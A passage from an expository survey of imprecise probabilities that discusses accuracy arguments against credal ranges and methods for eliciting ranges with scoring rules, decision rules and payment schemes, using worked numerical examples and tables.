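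The theorem relies on a severe requirement. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%, reporting that range must serve her as well as reporting 0.5 would if the chance is 50%, and as well as reporting 0.7 would if it is 70%. It isn't surprising that no useful score can meet this requirement. The dominance proof is more worrying because it requires only that no single number beat an honest range whether or not it rains.

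### Six conditions that cannot all hold

Joyce and other philosophers hold that accuracy, or closeness to the truth, is what makes a belief rational, and they measure it with the same formulas that forecasters use as scores. Joyce also thinks that some evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that combining these two views requires giving up at least one of six conditions.

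| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Imprecision | A belief about a claim is a set of probabilities, which may contain one number or many |
| Quantifiability | A single number measures how inaccurate a belief is |
| Extensionality | That number depends only on the belief and on whether the claim is true |
| Continuity | Similar ranges are similarly inaccurate |
| Admissibility | If you count a belief as rational, you must also count any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth |
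| Strict immodesty | A rational person finds only her own belief rational |

The argument from two routes shows that the six conditions conflict. It produces two ranges, the first at least as accurate as the second whatever the truth is. Someone who holds the second must consider her own belief rational. Admissibility then requires her to consider the first rational too, which violates strict immodesty.

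Some philosophers, including Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb, have taken the result as a reason to reject ranges, which a precise Bayesian can do without giving anything up.

Joyce keeps ranges and gives up quantifiability. If a belief is a set of numbers, its inaccuracy might be a set of numbers too. Under the Brier score, the range [1/3, 2/3] would have an inaccuracy of anywhere from 1/9 to 4/9 if the claim is true, and the same if it is false. A belief of 1/2 has an inaccuracy of 1/4, which falls inside that interval, so neither belief is clearly more accurate and no number dominates the range. (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane also abandon the single number, in favour of a lexicographic score that uses a second penalty to break ties in the first.)

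Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler object that Joyce's reason for giving up quantifiability applies to exact beliefs as well. Someone may be accurate about the weather in Seattle and inaccurate about the geography of Germany. To sum up her accuracy in one number, we have to decide how much each subject matters, and accuracy doesn't settle that. Joyce could answer that weighing two claims against each other is a different problem from scoring a belief about one claim. Even so, many of the arguments from accuracy to the ordinary rules of probability fail under his proposal, because they need accuracy to be a single number.

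Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would give up strict immodesty instead. If Jules thinks rain is 90% likely and Jim thinks it is 90.1% likely, strict immodesty requires each to regard the other as irrational, which seems excessive. Joyce defends strict immodesty by arguing that a person undermines her own belief if she expects a different belief to be more accurate, but this doesn't show that a different belief can't be equally good. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler therefore propose a milder condition, that a rational person always counts her own belief among the rational ones.

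Relaxing the condition has a price, which they also work out. Besides the milder condition, they assume that rational people avoid dominated beliefs, and they add three modest requirements for comparing sets of probabilities:

- If every probability in one set is closer to the truth than every probability in another, the first set is more accurate.
- Adding probabilities that are further from the truth than those already in a set can't make it more accurate.
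- Adding probabilities that are at least as close can't make it less accurate.

By their Theorem 4.1, every range then has exactly the same inaccuracy as some single number between its two ends, whatever the truth is. If that number is the midpoint, [0, 1] and 0.5 always receive the same penalty.

They accept that such a measure is useless to an experimenter who wants to find out what people believe. An honest forecaster does no better or worse by reporting her range, so any slight preference for a tidy answer will decide what she says. They don't think this counts against ranges as beliefs, because in their view the width of a range should reflect the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. In their example, Alison is a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops. Bill thinks so only because he believes that every nineteenth-century president did.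 The two are equally accurate on this question, though Alison has much better evidence.

### The mystery coin

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, considers someone who knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. Defenders of ranges say this person must adopt the range [0.05, 0.95] as their credence in heads. Schoenfield argues that if the rules of rational belief are grounded in accuracy, they cannot require that range.

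She begins with accuracy measured by a single number. She requires that the scores of single probabilities vary continuously from worst to best, that ranges score within the same limits, and that no range or single probability is dominated. Suppose the coin lands heads. By continuity, for any range, some single probability is exactly as accurate. If the two differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails, one would dominate the other, which she has ruled out, so they must be equally accurate then too. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the range to that single probability, and so can't require the range. She later found that Dennis Lindley had proved a related result in 1982, which converts upper and lower bounds on a belief into probabilities.

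The worse-end score is an example of what her conditions exclude. It penalizes the range [0.25, 0.75] and the number 0.25 equally if the event happens, but penalizes the range more if it doesn't, so the number dominates the range.

Schoenfield's argument still applies, at least for this coin, if accuracy is measured by a set of numbers, as Joyce proposes. Someone who believes [0.05, 0.95] about heads also believes [0.05, 0.95] about tails, so however the coin lands, they have assigned that range to one true claim and one false one. Schoenfield assumes that nothing else affects accuracy in such a simple case, so the range is equally accurate either way. The same is true of believing 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when it landed tails, and so would dominate 0.5. Schoenfield has ruled that out, so 0.5 is never less accurate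 than the range.

But by the same argument, the range is never less accurate than 0.5. Someone who knows that a coin is fair would have no accuracy-based reason to assign heads 0.5 rather than the range, although nearly everyone agrees that she should assign 0.5. Schoenfield concludes that those who base rationality on accuracy should hold that ranges are not even permitted. They could then let numbers dominate ranges in accuracy, which would restore a reason to assign 0.5 to the fair coin. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that the standard accuracy-based approaches also have the odd consequence that you could rationally switch back and forth between a range and a number without learning anything.

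Schoenfield doesn't conclude that everyone must have an exact probability for everything. She finds it implausible that our evidence about who will win an election requires a probability as exact as 0.63451. She suggests that what a person believes, or should believe, may sometimes be indeterminate, and that this may differ from having a definite belief in the form of a range. Someone who thinks that evidence can require a range for reasons other than accuracy can still accept every step of her argument. For that person, the theorems show that scoring won't make a forecaster report her range, but they don't settle whether she is right to have one.

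### Which number the forecaster reports

The dominance proof shows that some number beats each range, but not which number a forecaster will choose. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) works out the choice for a forecaster who believes a range, has to report one number, and follows the worst-case rule.

Every score considered here has one number whose penalty is the same whether or not the event happens. For the Brier score, it is 0.5. If that number lies within the forecaster's range, she reports it, because any other number would give her a larger expected penalty for some probability in the range. If it lies outside, she reports the end of her range closest to it. Another strictly proper score has a penalty for reporting q of 1 − 3q² + 2q³ if the event happens and 2q³ if it doesn't. Those penalties are equal at 1/√3, or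 about 0.577.

| What she believes | Report under the Brier score | Report under the other score |
|---|---|---|
| [0.05, 0.95] | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| [0.25, 0.75] | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| [0.52, 0.7] | 0.52 | 0.577 |
| [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| exactly 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The two scores elicit the same number from anyone with an exact belief, but they elicit different numbers, 0.5 and 0.577, from someone whose belief is the range [0.25, 0.75]. Her evidence is the same under both scores, so the difference comes entirely from the formula.

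A forecaster with a different decision rule might report another number, such as a weighted average over her range. But a number outside her range always has a higher expected penalty than the nearest end, under every probability in the range. Someone who believes [0.25, 0.75] therefore never has a reason to report 0.9. The score leads her to false precision by favouring a single number inside the range, and if she is cautious, that number is towards the middle of the scale. If a model trained on a proper score says 95% when the evidence supports anything from 50% to 70%, these theorems don't explain why. The cause must be something else, perhaps too little data or a second reward for sounding confident.

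The theorems also apply only to a penalty computed from one report and one outcome. They don't cover a score that depends on how someone will use the forecast, or one computed from several flips of the same coin. A similar impossibility holds for forecasters who report a second-order distribution and are scored on a single outcome.

### Konek's case for letting some ranges lose

Konek (2019), in *IP Scoring Rules*, thinks that a good score should let some ranges dominate others, and that the impossibility results wrongly assume this is a defect. His reason is that avoiding error and pinning down the truth are competing aims. A wide range probably includes a number close to the truth, but a narrow one excludes more of the numbers that are far from it. Some ranges balance the two aims poorly, and Konek thinks a score should mark them down.

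Konek's own score combines the two aims. The penalty for a range is α times the penalty of its best number plus (1 − α) times the penalty of its worst, so a higher α puts more weight on avoiding error. With the Brier score and α = 0.7, the range [0.3, 0.7] gets a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 whether or not the event happens. Reporting 0.5 gets 0.25, so the range does better here. If α is 0.5 or less, only single numbers are undominated. If α is 0.7, the only undominated single numbers are 0 and 1, and the other undominated reports are ranges, including [0.1, 0.377] and [0.5, 0.845].

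This doesn't contradict the dominance proof, because the score doesn't meet one of the proof's assumptions. [0.3, 0.7] lies below the curve, so someone who knows that a coin is fair will report [0.3, 0.7] too. Someone who believes exactly 0.7 minimizes her expected penalty by reporting [0.5, 0.845]. Each exact belief has its own best range, so the score in effect relabels the numbers. Someone who knows only that the chance is between 0.05 and 0.95 and follows the worst-case rule also reports [0.3, 0.7], because its penalty is certain to be 0.21 and every other report could bring a larger one. The fair coin and the mystery coin therefore still receive the same report, although it is now a range.

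α sets the width of the range. For someone who believes 0.5, the best report is [1 − α, α], so an α of 0.6 produces [0.4, 0.6] and an α of 0.9 produces [0.1, 0.9]. Konek accepts this, saying that two people can respond to the same evidence with different ranges because they care differently about avoiding error. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* likewise notes that only some measures of accuracy recommend ranges, and only when paired with certain decision rules. Konek's view is defensible as an account of what makes a belief valuable, but a width that the score's designer chose in advance doesn't tell a reader how much evidence lies behind a forecast.

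Konek proposes tailoring the score to the person when the aim is to find out what she believes, and points out that ordinary scores need this too. Suppose someone has £3 and values money logarithmically, so that losing a pound hurts more the less she has. She gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. If she has to pay her Brier penalty in pounds, her best report is 0.136, 0.243 and 0.621. Getting honest numbers from her requires learning how she values money and adjusting the payments. Konek suggests similarly using other methods of questioning to find a suitable score for someone who believes a range.

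You can adjust for how someone values money without learning what she thinks about the weather. But to choose the right α for her, you must already know something about how wide her range is, because each range, apart from certainty, is undominated for only one value of α.

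## Eliciting a range by ordering scores or collecting acceptable forecasts

Someone whose belief is a range of probabilities has no single expected penalty to minimise, so "proper for ranges" has no meaning until we say how she chooses between reports. The dominance proof needed only the assumption that she never picks a dominated report, but to show that a score does elicit a range, we have to specify a particular rule for her choice.

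### Three rules for choosing

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three such rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their example, the chance of an event is between 0.25 and 0.75, and you choose one of three options.

| Option | Expected payoff at a chance of 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 if the event happens | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
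| $1 if it doesn't | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| 40 cents for certain | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

- The worst-case rule picks the 40 cents, since either bet could be worth only 25.
- E-admissibility, which comes from Isaac Levi, permits an option if it is best for at least one probability in the credal set. It permits either bet and forbids the 40 cents, because one of the bets is worth at least 50 cents whatever the chance is.
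- Maximality is the permissive rule described earlier, which forbids an option only if a single rival is better for every probability in the credal set. It permits all three options here. The bet on the event is worth less than 40 cents at a chance of 0.25, and the bet against it is worth less at 0.75, so neither beats the 40 cents throughout.

If the credal set contains only one probability, all three rules reduce to maximising expected payoff.

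In an early talk, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities [IP]*, explain E-admissibility by imagining a team whose members want the same things but assign different probabilities. An option is E-admissible if at least one member would choose it. The 40 cents is not E-admissible, because no member would choose it.

Maximality can permit an option that is worse than tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to take. The coin toss gives an expected payoff of 50 cents whatever the event's chance, which beats the 40 cents that maximality permitted. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, uses a similar mixture to argue that maximality permits too much. The argument doesn't apply to E-admissibility, because it only permits options that are best for some probability, and no mixture of the other options can do better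 at that probability.

Troffaes also points out that E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options as evidence narrows the credal set, whereas the worst-case rule usually picks one option even for someone who knows nothing. The options a person finds acceptable under E-admissibility or maximality therefore give information about how wide her range is. Under the worst-case rule she makes a single choice, so a questioner has to give her two different problems to learn both ends of her range.

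### One score for each end

The traditional way to find both ends of a forecaster's range is to ask for the most she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and the least she would accept for selling one. But Schervish and colleagues point out that this fails if she suspects that the person trading with her already knows the answer. Her only sure way to avoid a loss is then to offer to buy at $0 and sell at $1, which makes her range look like [0, 1]. A forecaster who is scored isn't trading with anyone, so she has no reason to protect herself in this way.

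Seidenfeld and colleagues adapted the Brier score to elicit one end at a time from a forecaster who follows the worst-case rule. For penalties, that rule means choosing the report whose highest expected penalty is lowest. Under the ordinary Brier score, the outcome she has to fear depends on what she reports. Below 0.5, she does worse if the event happens, and above 0.5 she does worse if it doesn't. The lower-Brier score, which is the separate penalty for a low end from the earlier example, removes this dependence by adding 1 whenever the event doesn't happen. The extra 1 is the same for every report, so someone with an exact belief still does best by reporting it. But now, for any report above 0, the bad outcome is that the event doesn't happen. If the chance of the event is p and she reports x, the expected penalty is

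p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)(1 + x²) = 1 − 2px + x².

This falls as p rises, so the worst case is always the low end of her range, a. Her worst expected penalty is 1 − 2ax + x², which equals (x − a)² + 1 − a². It is smallest when x = a, so she reports the low end.

The upper-Brier score adds the 1 when the event does happen, so the expected penalty is 2p(1 − x) + x². This rises with p, so the worst case is the high end, p = b. The penalty there is (x − b)² + 2b − b², which is smallest when x = b.

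Changing the added constant can change which number in her range a worst-case forecaster reports. If a designer adds c to the ordinary Brier penalty when the event doesn't happen, the two penalties are equal at x = (1 − c)/2, and she reports the number in her range closest to that point. The point is 0.5 when c = 0 and 0.4 when c = 0.2. When c = 1 it is 0, so she reports the low end of her range. When c = −1 it is 1, so she reports the high end, and the score is the upper-Brier score apart from a constant that doesn't affect her report.

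The economist Christopher Chambers proved a more general version of this in *Proper scoring rules for general decision models* (2008). Under an ordinary proper score, a worst-case forecaster always announces a probability from her own set, and for any probability in the set, some score makes her announce it. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* proves that, for a given score, she reports the probability in her range at which an honest forecaster would expect the largest penalty. For the ordinary Brier score, that expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. For the lower-Brier score it is 1 − p², which is largest at the low end, and for the upper-Brier score it is 2p − p², which is largest at the high end.

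Some machine learning also follows the worst-case rule. In multi-distribution learning, a developer minimises the worst expected loss over several distributions, whereas ordinary training minimises the expected loss under one. *Property elicitation on imprecise probabilities* (2025) examines which features of a set of distributions this procedure can determine.

### Ranking by the low end, then the high end

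A forecaster could now report both ends of her range, with the lower-Brier score grading the low end and the upper-Brier score grading the high end. The lexicographic score of Seidenfeld and colleagues keeps the two penalties separate, ranking reports by their lower-Brier penalty and using the upper-Brier penalty only to break ties.

The table applies this to a forecaster whose range is [0.25, 0.75]. It ranks the reports from best to worst and gives each report's worst expected penalty on each score. The last column shows the result if the designer added the two penalties.

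| Report | Worst lower-Brier penalty | Worst upper-Brier penalty | Worst case of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75] | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 1.625 |
| [0.25, 0.5] | 0.9375 | 1 | 1.6875 |
| [0.25, 0.25] | 0.9375 | 1.1875 | 1.875 |
| [0.2, 0.75] | 0.94 | 0.9375 | 1.6775 |
| [0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only reports with a low end of exactly 0.25 tie for the best lower-Brier penalty. Among those, a high end of 0.75 gets the best upper-Brier score, so the honest range, [0.25, 0.75], ranks first. Someone who knows that a coin is fair would report [0.5, 0.5] under the same score. The lexicographic score therefore distinguishes the fair coin from a coin of unknown bias, which no continuous score can reliably do with a single number (Proposition 5).

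Adding the penalties loses this, as it did for the range [0, 1]. For a report with ends x and y, the expected sum at a chance of p is 1 + x² + y² + 2p(1 − x − y). The honest report [0.25, 0.75] gives 1.625 at every chance, while [0.5, 0.5] gives a lower sum, 1.5. When the penalties are added, she must guard against a single worst chance, and the best report for any single chance is that chance at both ends.

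Weighting the upper-Brier penalty far less than the lower-Brier penalty doesn't help. If it counts for a hundredth as much, the worst chance for the weighted sum is 0.25, and she does best by reporting 0.25 for both ends. Her worst expected penalty is then 0.9419, against 0.9444 for the honest range. However small the weight, she has no reason to report the high end correctly, because she judges it at the chance that is worst for the low end.

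Under strict priority, even a tiny error at the low end outweighs any error at the high end. In the table, [0.25, 0.25] ranks above [0.2, 0.75], although its high end is completely wrong and the other report is only slightly off at the low end. It would still rank higher if the other report were [0.249, 0.75]. This doesn't affect a forecaster who knows her range exactly, but for one who can only approximate the low end, the high end hardly ever counts. Monetary payments can't reproduce this ranking, because a large enough saving on one payment always makes up for a small loss on another.

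In their talk, Seidenfeld and colleagues order reports in another way. They score only the high end of a range if the event happens and only the low end if it doesn't, so a report of [0, 1] never gets a penalty. To keep [0, 1] from beating everything, they compare a report only with rivals that are at least as informative. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and a forecaster gives each the range [0.10, 0.35]. These ranges are inconsistent, because if two of the chances are at most 0.35, the third must be at least 0.30. Counting the matching forecasts that each thing won't happen, the total penalty is 0.885. Giving each the range [0.25, 0.50], which is just as wide, lowers it to 0.750. The method detects inconsistent ranges, but a forecaster who answers [0, 1] to everything still gets a perfect score, so it gives forecasters no reason to report how much they know.

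### Collecting every acceptable forecast

Reporting both ends of a range doesn't distinguish the factory coin, whose bias is either 1/4 or 3/4, from a coin whose bias could be anything in between. In their 2025 paper *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish and colleagues distinguish the two by keeping an ordinary strictly proper score for single numbers and asking the forecaster for every forecast she finds acceptable, rather than just one. The set she reports depends on how she chooses.

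If a forecaster uses E-admissibility, she accepts any forecast that has the best expected score under at least one probability in her credal set. Under a strictly proper score, the only best report for each probability is that probability itself, so the acceptable forecasts are exactly the members of the set.

If she uses maximality, the acceptable forecasts form the closed convex hull of the credal set, which is the set with any gaps filled in and its endpoints included. This is because a forecast's expected penalty grows as the forecast moves away from the true chance in either direction. If a forecast lies between two members of the set, any higher forecast does worse than it at the lower member, and any lower forecast does worse at the higher member, so no other forecast beats it at both. A forecast beyond the ends of the set does worse than the nearest end at every member, so she rejects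 it.

If she uses the worst-case rule, she accepts only one number, which under the Brier score is the number closest to 0.5 between the ends of her set.

| Credal set | E-admissibility | Maximality | Worst-case rule (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0.25, 0.75} | 0.25 and 0.75 | everything from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| [0.25, 0.75] | everything from 0.25 to 0.75 | everything from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
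| [0.6, 0.8] | everything from 0.6 to 0.8 | everything from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the factory coin, a forecast of 0.5 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 whichever kind of coin it is. The honest forecast for each kind has an expected penalty of 0.1875 if the coin is of that kind, so 0.5 is never the best report and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps 0.5 because a forecast of 0.25 has an expected penalty of 0.4375 if the bias is 0.75, as does a forecast of 0.75 if the bias is 0.25. Troffaes's coin toss ruled out the 40 cents, but it doesn't rule out 0.5, because choosing at random between forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 has an expected penalty of 0.3125 for either kind of coin, which is worse than 0.25.

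A forecaster who minimizes her worst-case expected penalty and whose range is [0.6, 0.8] reports 0.6, which limits that penalty to 0.24. Reporting either 0.5 or 0.7 would raise the worst case to 0.25. A reader who receives her 0.6 learns nothing about the upper end of her range.

Filling in the gaps in the set can add beliefs that nobody holds. Schervish and colleagues describe two experts who agree that two events are independent. One gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging the experts' probabilities gives 0.5 for each event and 0.28 for both together. If one event happens, the probability of the other is then 0.56 rather than 0.5, so the events are not independent under the average, although both experts say they are. Similarly, if the answer to a question is 10% on one reading and 90% on another, filling in the gap adds 50%, which is wrong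 on both readings.

The method extends to several events if the designer adds up their proper scores and asks for lists with one forecast per event. The E-admissible lists again match the members of the credal set. In Ellsberg's urn, acceptable pairs of forecasts for blue and yellow would include (0, 2/3), (1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/6). Each pair sums to 2/3, and separate ranges for the two colours would not show this.

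The results for E-admissibility and maximality are also the same under every strictly proper score, but the worst-case forecast varies with the score and with how the questioner divides the question. Suppose someone knows nothing about which of three outcomes will occur, and the questioner uses the Brier score to grade her forecasts for "outcome 1" and "outcome 1 or 2". Under the worst-case rule, she forecasts 0.5 for both, which implies that outcome 2 has no chance. If she then learns that outcome 1 didn't happen, her forecasts imply that outcome 3 is certain. If the questioner instead asks about each outcome separately, she forecasts one third for each.

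### Depending on a disputed rule

A reader can't interpret the forecaster's answers without knowing which decision rule she used. If she accepts everything from 0.25 to 0.75, her credal set could be the whole range, or just {0.25, 0.75} if she uses maximality. If she accepts only 0.5, she may believe exactly 0.5, or she may be a worst-case forecaster with any range that contains it. The two-tier score has the same weakness because it relies on her following the worst-case rule for each end of the range.

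Researchers have not agreed on which rule the decision-maker should use. Troffaes concludes that the choice depends on what she wants from a rule and how much computation the rule needs. Schervish and colleagues object that the worst-case rule leads to inconsistent plans when decisions come one after another. They also show that it can miss a preference that every probability in the set supports. Suppose the probability of an event is above 0.4 and at most 0.75. A bet that pays $1 if the event happens is worth more than 40 cents at every probability in the set. But its value can be as close to 40 cents as you like, so the worst-case rule ranks the bet equal to receiving 40 cents for certain.

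E-admissibility avoids that problem, but it rules out the certain 40 cents in the first example, which a cautious person might well want and may be unable to replace with a mix of the bets. Someone could combine the rules by discarding the options that aren't E-admissible and applying the worst-case rule to the rest. The lower- and upper-Brier scores would still work for that person when eliciting one end of the range at a time, provided the range includes its endpoints, because each endpoint is the best report for someone who believes exactly that number.

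Richard Pettigrew objects more generally to departures from expected utility. In *On choosing how to choose* (2023), he asks whether a person who follows a decision theory could use that theory to choose it, and shows that many alternatives to expected utility fail this test. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek find that theories that allow for attitudes to risk can also undermine themselves in this way, depending on which decisions a person expects to face. These results give a precise Bayesian a reason to distrust the alternatives. They are less helpful to someone who has only a range of probabilities, because she can't maximise expected utility without first picking a probability that her evidence doesn't supply.

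For elicitation, though, which rule the forecaster follows matters more than which rule is rational. A questioner could test this by offering her a choice between the two bets and the 40 cents before asking for any forecasts. If she takes the 40 cents, she isn't using E-admissibility. If she takes one of the bets, she isn't using the worst-case rule, but she could be using either of the other two rules.

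### Paying for a list

Even if everyone agreed on E-admissibility, we could use the 2025 result only to identify which forecasts a person finds acceptable. It wouldn't give her a reason to list them all. The score is defined for a single forecast, so someone has to decide what penalty a list gets.

Scoring a list by only its worse forecast, or only its better one, fails just as it did for the two ends of a range. If a random draw decides which forecast counts, the honest list {0.25, 0.75} for the factory coin gets an average Brier penalty of (0.5625 + 0.0625)/2 = 0.3125, whether or not the coin lands heads. Listing only 0.5 would get 0.25 either way, so the honest list is dominated. If the forecaster picks one forecast to submit before the flip, the rest of the list doesn't affect her penalty, so she can add or omit other forecasts freely.

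Observing her forecasts won't reveal the list either. Each forecast shows one number she finds acceptable, and E-admissibility lets someone with the range [0.6, 0.8] submit 0.6 every time. If she submitted 0.6 once and 0.8 later without learning anything in between, that would suggest a range, but the rule doesn't lead her to do so.

The method therefore suits an expert who is willing to describe her beliefs and needs only a clear question. A forecaster who cares only about her score has no reason to give a complete list. Singh and colleagues look for such a reason in the needs of the person who will act on the forecast.

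## Eliciting a range by settling how it will be used

A user has to turn a range into an action. One who averages the two ends of [0.2, 0.6] will act as if the chance were 0.4, and a more cautious user may act on another number. Singh and colleagues propose that the user tell the forecaster how she will make this choice and then share the proceeds with the forecaster.

### Paying the forecaster a share

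Singh and colleagues treat the distributions in a credal set like voters who disagree about what to do. An aggregation rule combines their expected payoffs into one figure for each action. The scheme has four steps:

1. The user announces her aggregation rule.
2. The forecaster reports a range.
3. The user applies the rule to that range and takes the action with the highest figure.
4. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a fixed share of the user's payoff.

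Until now the forecaster had no single expected score to maximise. She gets one by applying the announced rule to her own credal set. She and the user then rank actions the same way, so an honest report leads the user to the action she also rates highest. No other report can lead to a better one, which makes the scheme proper for every aggregation rule. Theorem 4.2 doesn't rule this out, because it requires honesty to do at least as well under every distribution in the set.

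But other reports can score equally well. Suppose the user chooses a number between 0 and 1, and her loss is the squared difference between that number and the outcome, as under the Brier score. If she gives each end of the range half the weight, she chooses the midpoint, so a forecaster who believes [0.2, 0.6] gets the same score by reporting [0.3, 0.5] or 0.4. If she follows the worst-case rule instead, she chooses 0.5 whenever the range contains it, so [0.2, 0.6], [0, 1] and 0.5 all get the same score.

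Singh and colleagues prove that no Pareto-efficient rule avoids such ties (Lemma 4.10). A rule is Pareto-efficient if it ranks one action at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as good under every distribution in the set. They prove this by removing distributions from the honest set without changing the user's choice. The forecaster can then report the smaller set and score just as well.

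Even an exact probability is hard to elicit when the user has few options. Someone who only decides whether to carry an umbrella will do the same thing at 30% as at 70%, so her payoff can't reward the forecaster for distinguishing the two. The scheme is strictly proper for exact beliefs only if different probabilities call for different actions.

### Drawing the weight at random

Singh and colleagues break the ties by having the user choose her rule at random after she receives the report. The forecaster knows how the user will make the draw but not its result.

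Let w be the weight on the high end of the range, with 1 − w on the low end. For the honest report [0.2, 0.6], the user acts on 0.2 + 0.4w. The table shows the number the user acts on for several reports. The last column gives the extra penalty compared with the honest report when w is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the forecaster applies the same w to her own range.

| Report | Number at w = 0 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 1 | Average extra penalty |
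|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.2, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| [0.3, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0133 |
| [0, 0.8] | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0133 |
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 |

If a report is wrong by x at the low end and by y at the high end, the user acts on a number that is wrong by (1 − w)x + wy. The extra penalty is the square of that error. Its average over all the weights is (x² + xy + y²)/3, which is zero only when x and y are both zero. The first four reports tie at w = 0.5, but only the true endpoints give the right number at every w.

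The general result (Corollary 5.4) allows any distribution over the weights that has full support, meaning that every interval of weights has some chance of being drawn. For a yes/no event, a coin toss between the two ends of the range would also work, because each end would then have to be right on its own. Singh and colleagues simulated a forecaster who believes [0.4, 0.6]. With equal fixed weights, she could report 0.5 without lowering her expected score, and with a worst-case user, several other ranges scored as well as her true belief. With a uniformly random weight, only [0.4, 0.6] got the best expected score.

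### Judging a report by the drawn weight

This seems to contradict the dominance proof, but the theorem assumes that the forecaster judges her report using whatever weight the user draws. If w is 0, she evaluates it as if the chance were 0.2, and if w is 1, as if it were 0.6.

Suppose she only wants a low penalty. Averaged over the draw, the honest report [0.2, 0.6] gets a penalty of 0.373 if the event happens and 0.173 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.4 gets 0.36 and 0.16, so she does better with 0.4 whatever the chance of the event. Averaging over the draw leaves one penalty for each report and outcome, which is all the dominance proof requires. A random draw failed to elicit a list of acceptable forecasts for the same reason.

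Some forecasters might adopt the drawn weight anyway. An analyst may treat the client's rule as part of her instructions and try to give the best advice under it. Singh and colleagues also suggest that a range can be a joint report from several sources, such as weather stations that disagree. If the station that forecasts 0.2 is paid only when the user acts on the low end, and the station that forecasts 0.6 only when the user acts on the high end, each has an ordinary reason to be honest. But that amounts to scoring two exact forecasts separately. I don't think the random draw supplies the missing incentive for a single forecaster who cares only about her payment.

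The scheme is also demanding for the user, who has to act on a weight she didn't choose or work out afterwards what acting on it would have earned. For any fixed weight, she behaves exactly like someone with a single probability, so the strictness result doesn't cover a user who follows the worst-case rule, whose weights change from one action to another.

### When the data themselves vary

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, do assume a worst-case user, but they start from an explicit model of how the data arise. In their main model, each observation comes from one of a set of distributions, as when a coin's bias changes from flip to flip. The width of the range here reflects variation in the process, whereas for the mystery coin it reflected ignorance.

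The user picks her action by applying the worst-case rule to the forecast. The forecast's score is the highest expected loss that this action has under any distribution in the true set. No forecast scores better than the true set itself, though others may tie with it. Sometimes a single number does as well, but not always, as this example of theirs shows:

| Action | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't |
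|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

If the chance of the event can be anything from 0 to 1, C is the safest choice, with a worst expected loss of 5. But C's losses are the average of A's and B's, so at any single probability either A or B is at least as good as C. At 0.5 all three tie, and a user who then picks A risks an expected loss of 7. Reporting the range [0, 1] leads her to choose C, which no single number reliably does.

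The range also matters more when the forecaster doesn't know what the user stands to lose. Fröhlich and Williamson show that for every report that differs from the true set (ignoring gaps that averaging would fill), there is some loss function under which reporting the true set is strictly better. This guarantee is weaker than strict propriety, since a loss function that makes one false report strictly worse may not do so for another.

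### A good score with the wrong expected loss

With exact probabilities, the forecast that scores best is also calibrated. Fröhlich and Williamson find that the best-scoring forecast may not be calibrated when forecasts are ranges. They call a forecast calibrated if the loss it predicts for the user's action matches the worst expected loss she actually faces. They compare the predicted loss to an insurance premium. If the forecaster insured the user at that price, a calibrated premium would be just enough to keep the forecaster solvent in the worst case.

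In their umbrella example, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one. The chance of rain varies between 0.05 and 0.15. The worst expected loss is 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 without an umbrella and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 with one, so the user should carry one.

A forecast of exactly 0.15 leads to the same advice as the true range, so it gets the same score. But it gives a predicted loss of only 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085. An insurer who charged that much would lose an average of 0.01 a day whenever the chance of rain stayed at 0.05. The true range gives a predicted loss of 0.095, which covers the worst case.

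In a longer version of the example, honest daily ranges lead to worse decisions. The weather follows the pattern of one of two countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days that are cloudy | 40% | 90% |
| Chance of rain on a cloudy day | 95% | 85% |
| Chance of rain on a sunny day | 5% | 15% |
| Expected loss if the user always carries an umbrella | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| Expected loss if she carries it only on cloudy days | 0.029 | 0.027 |

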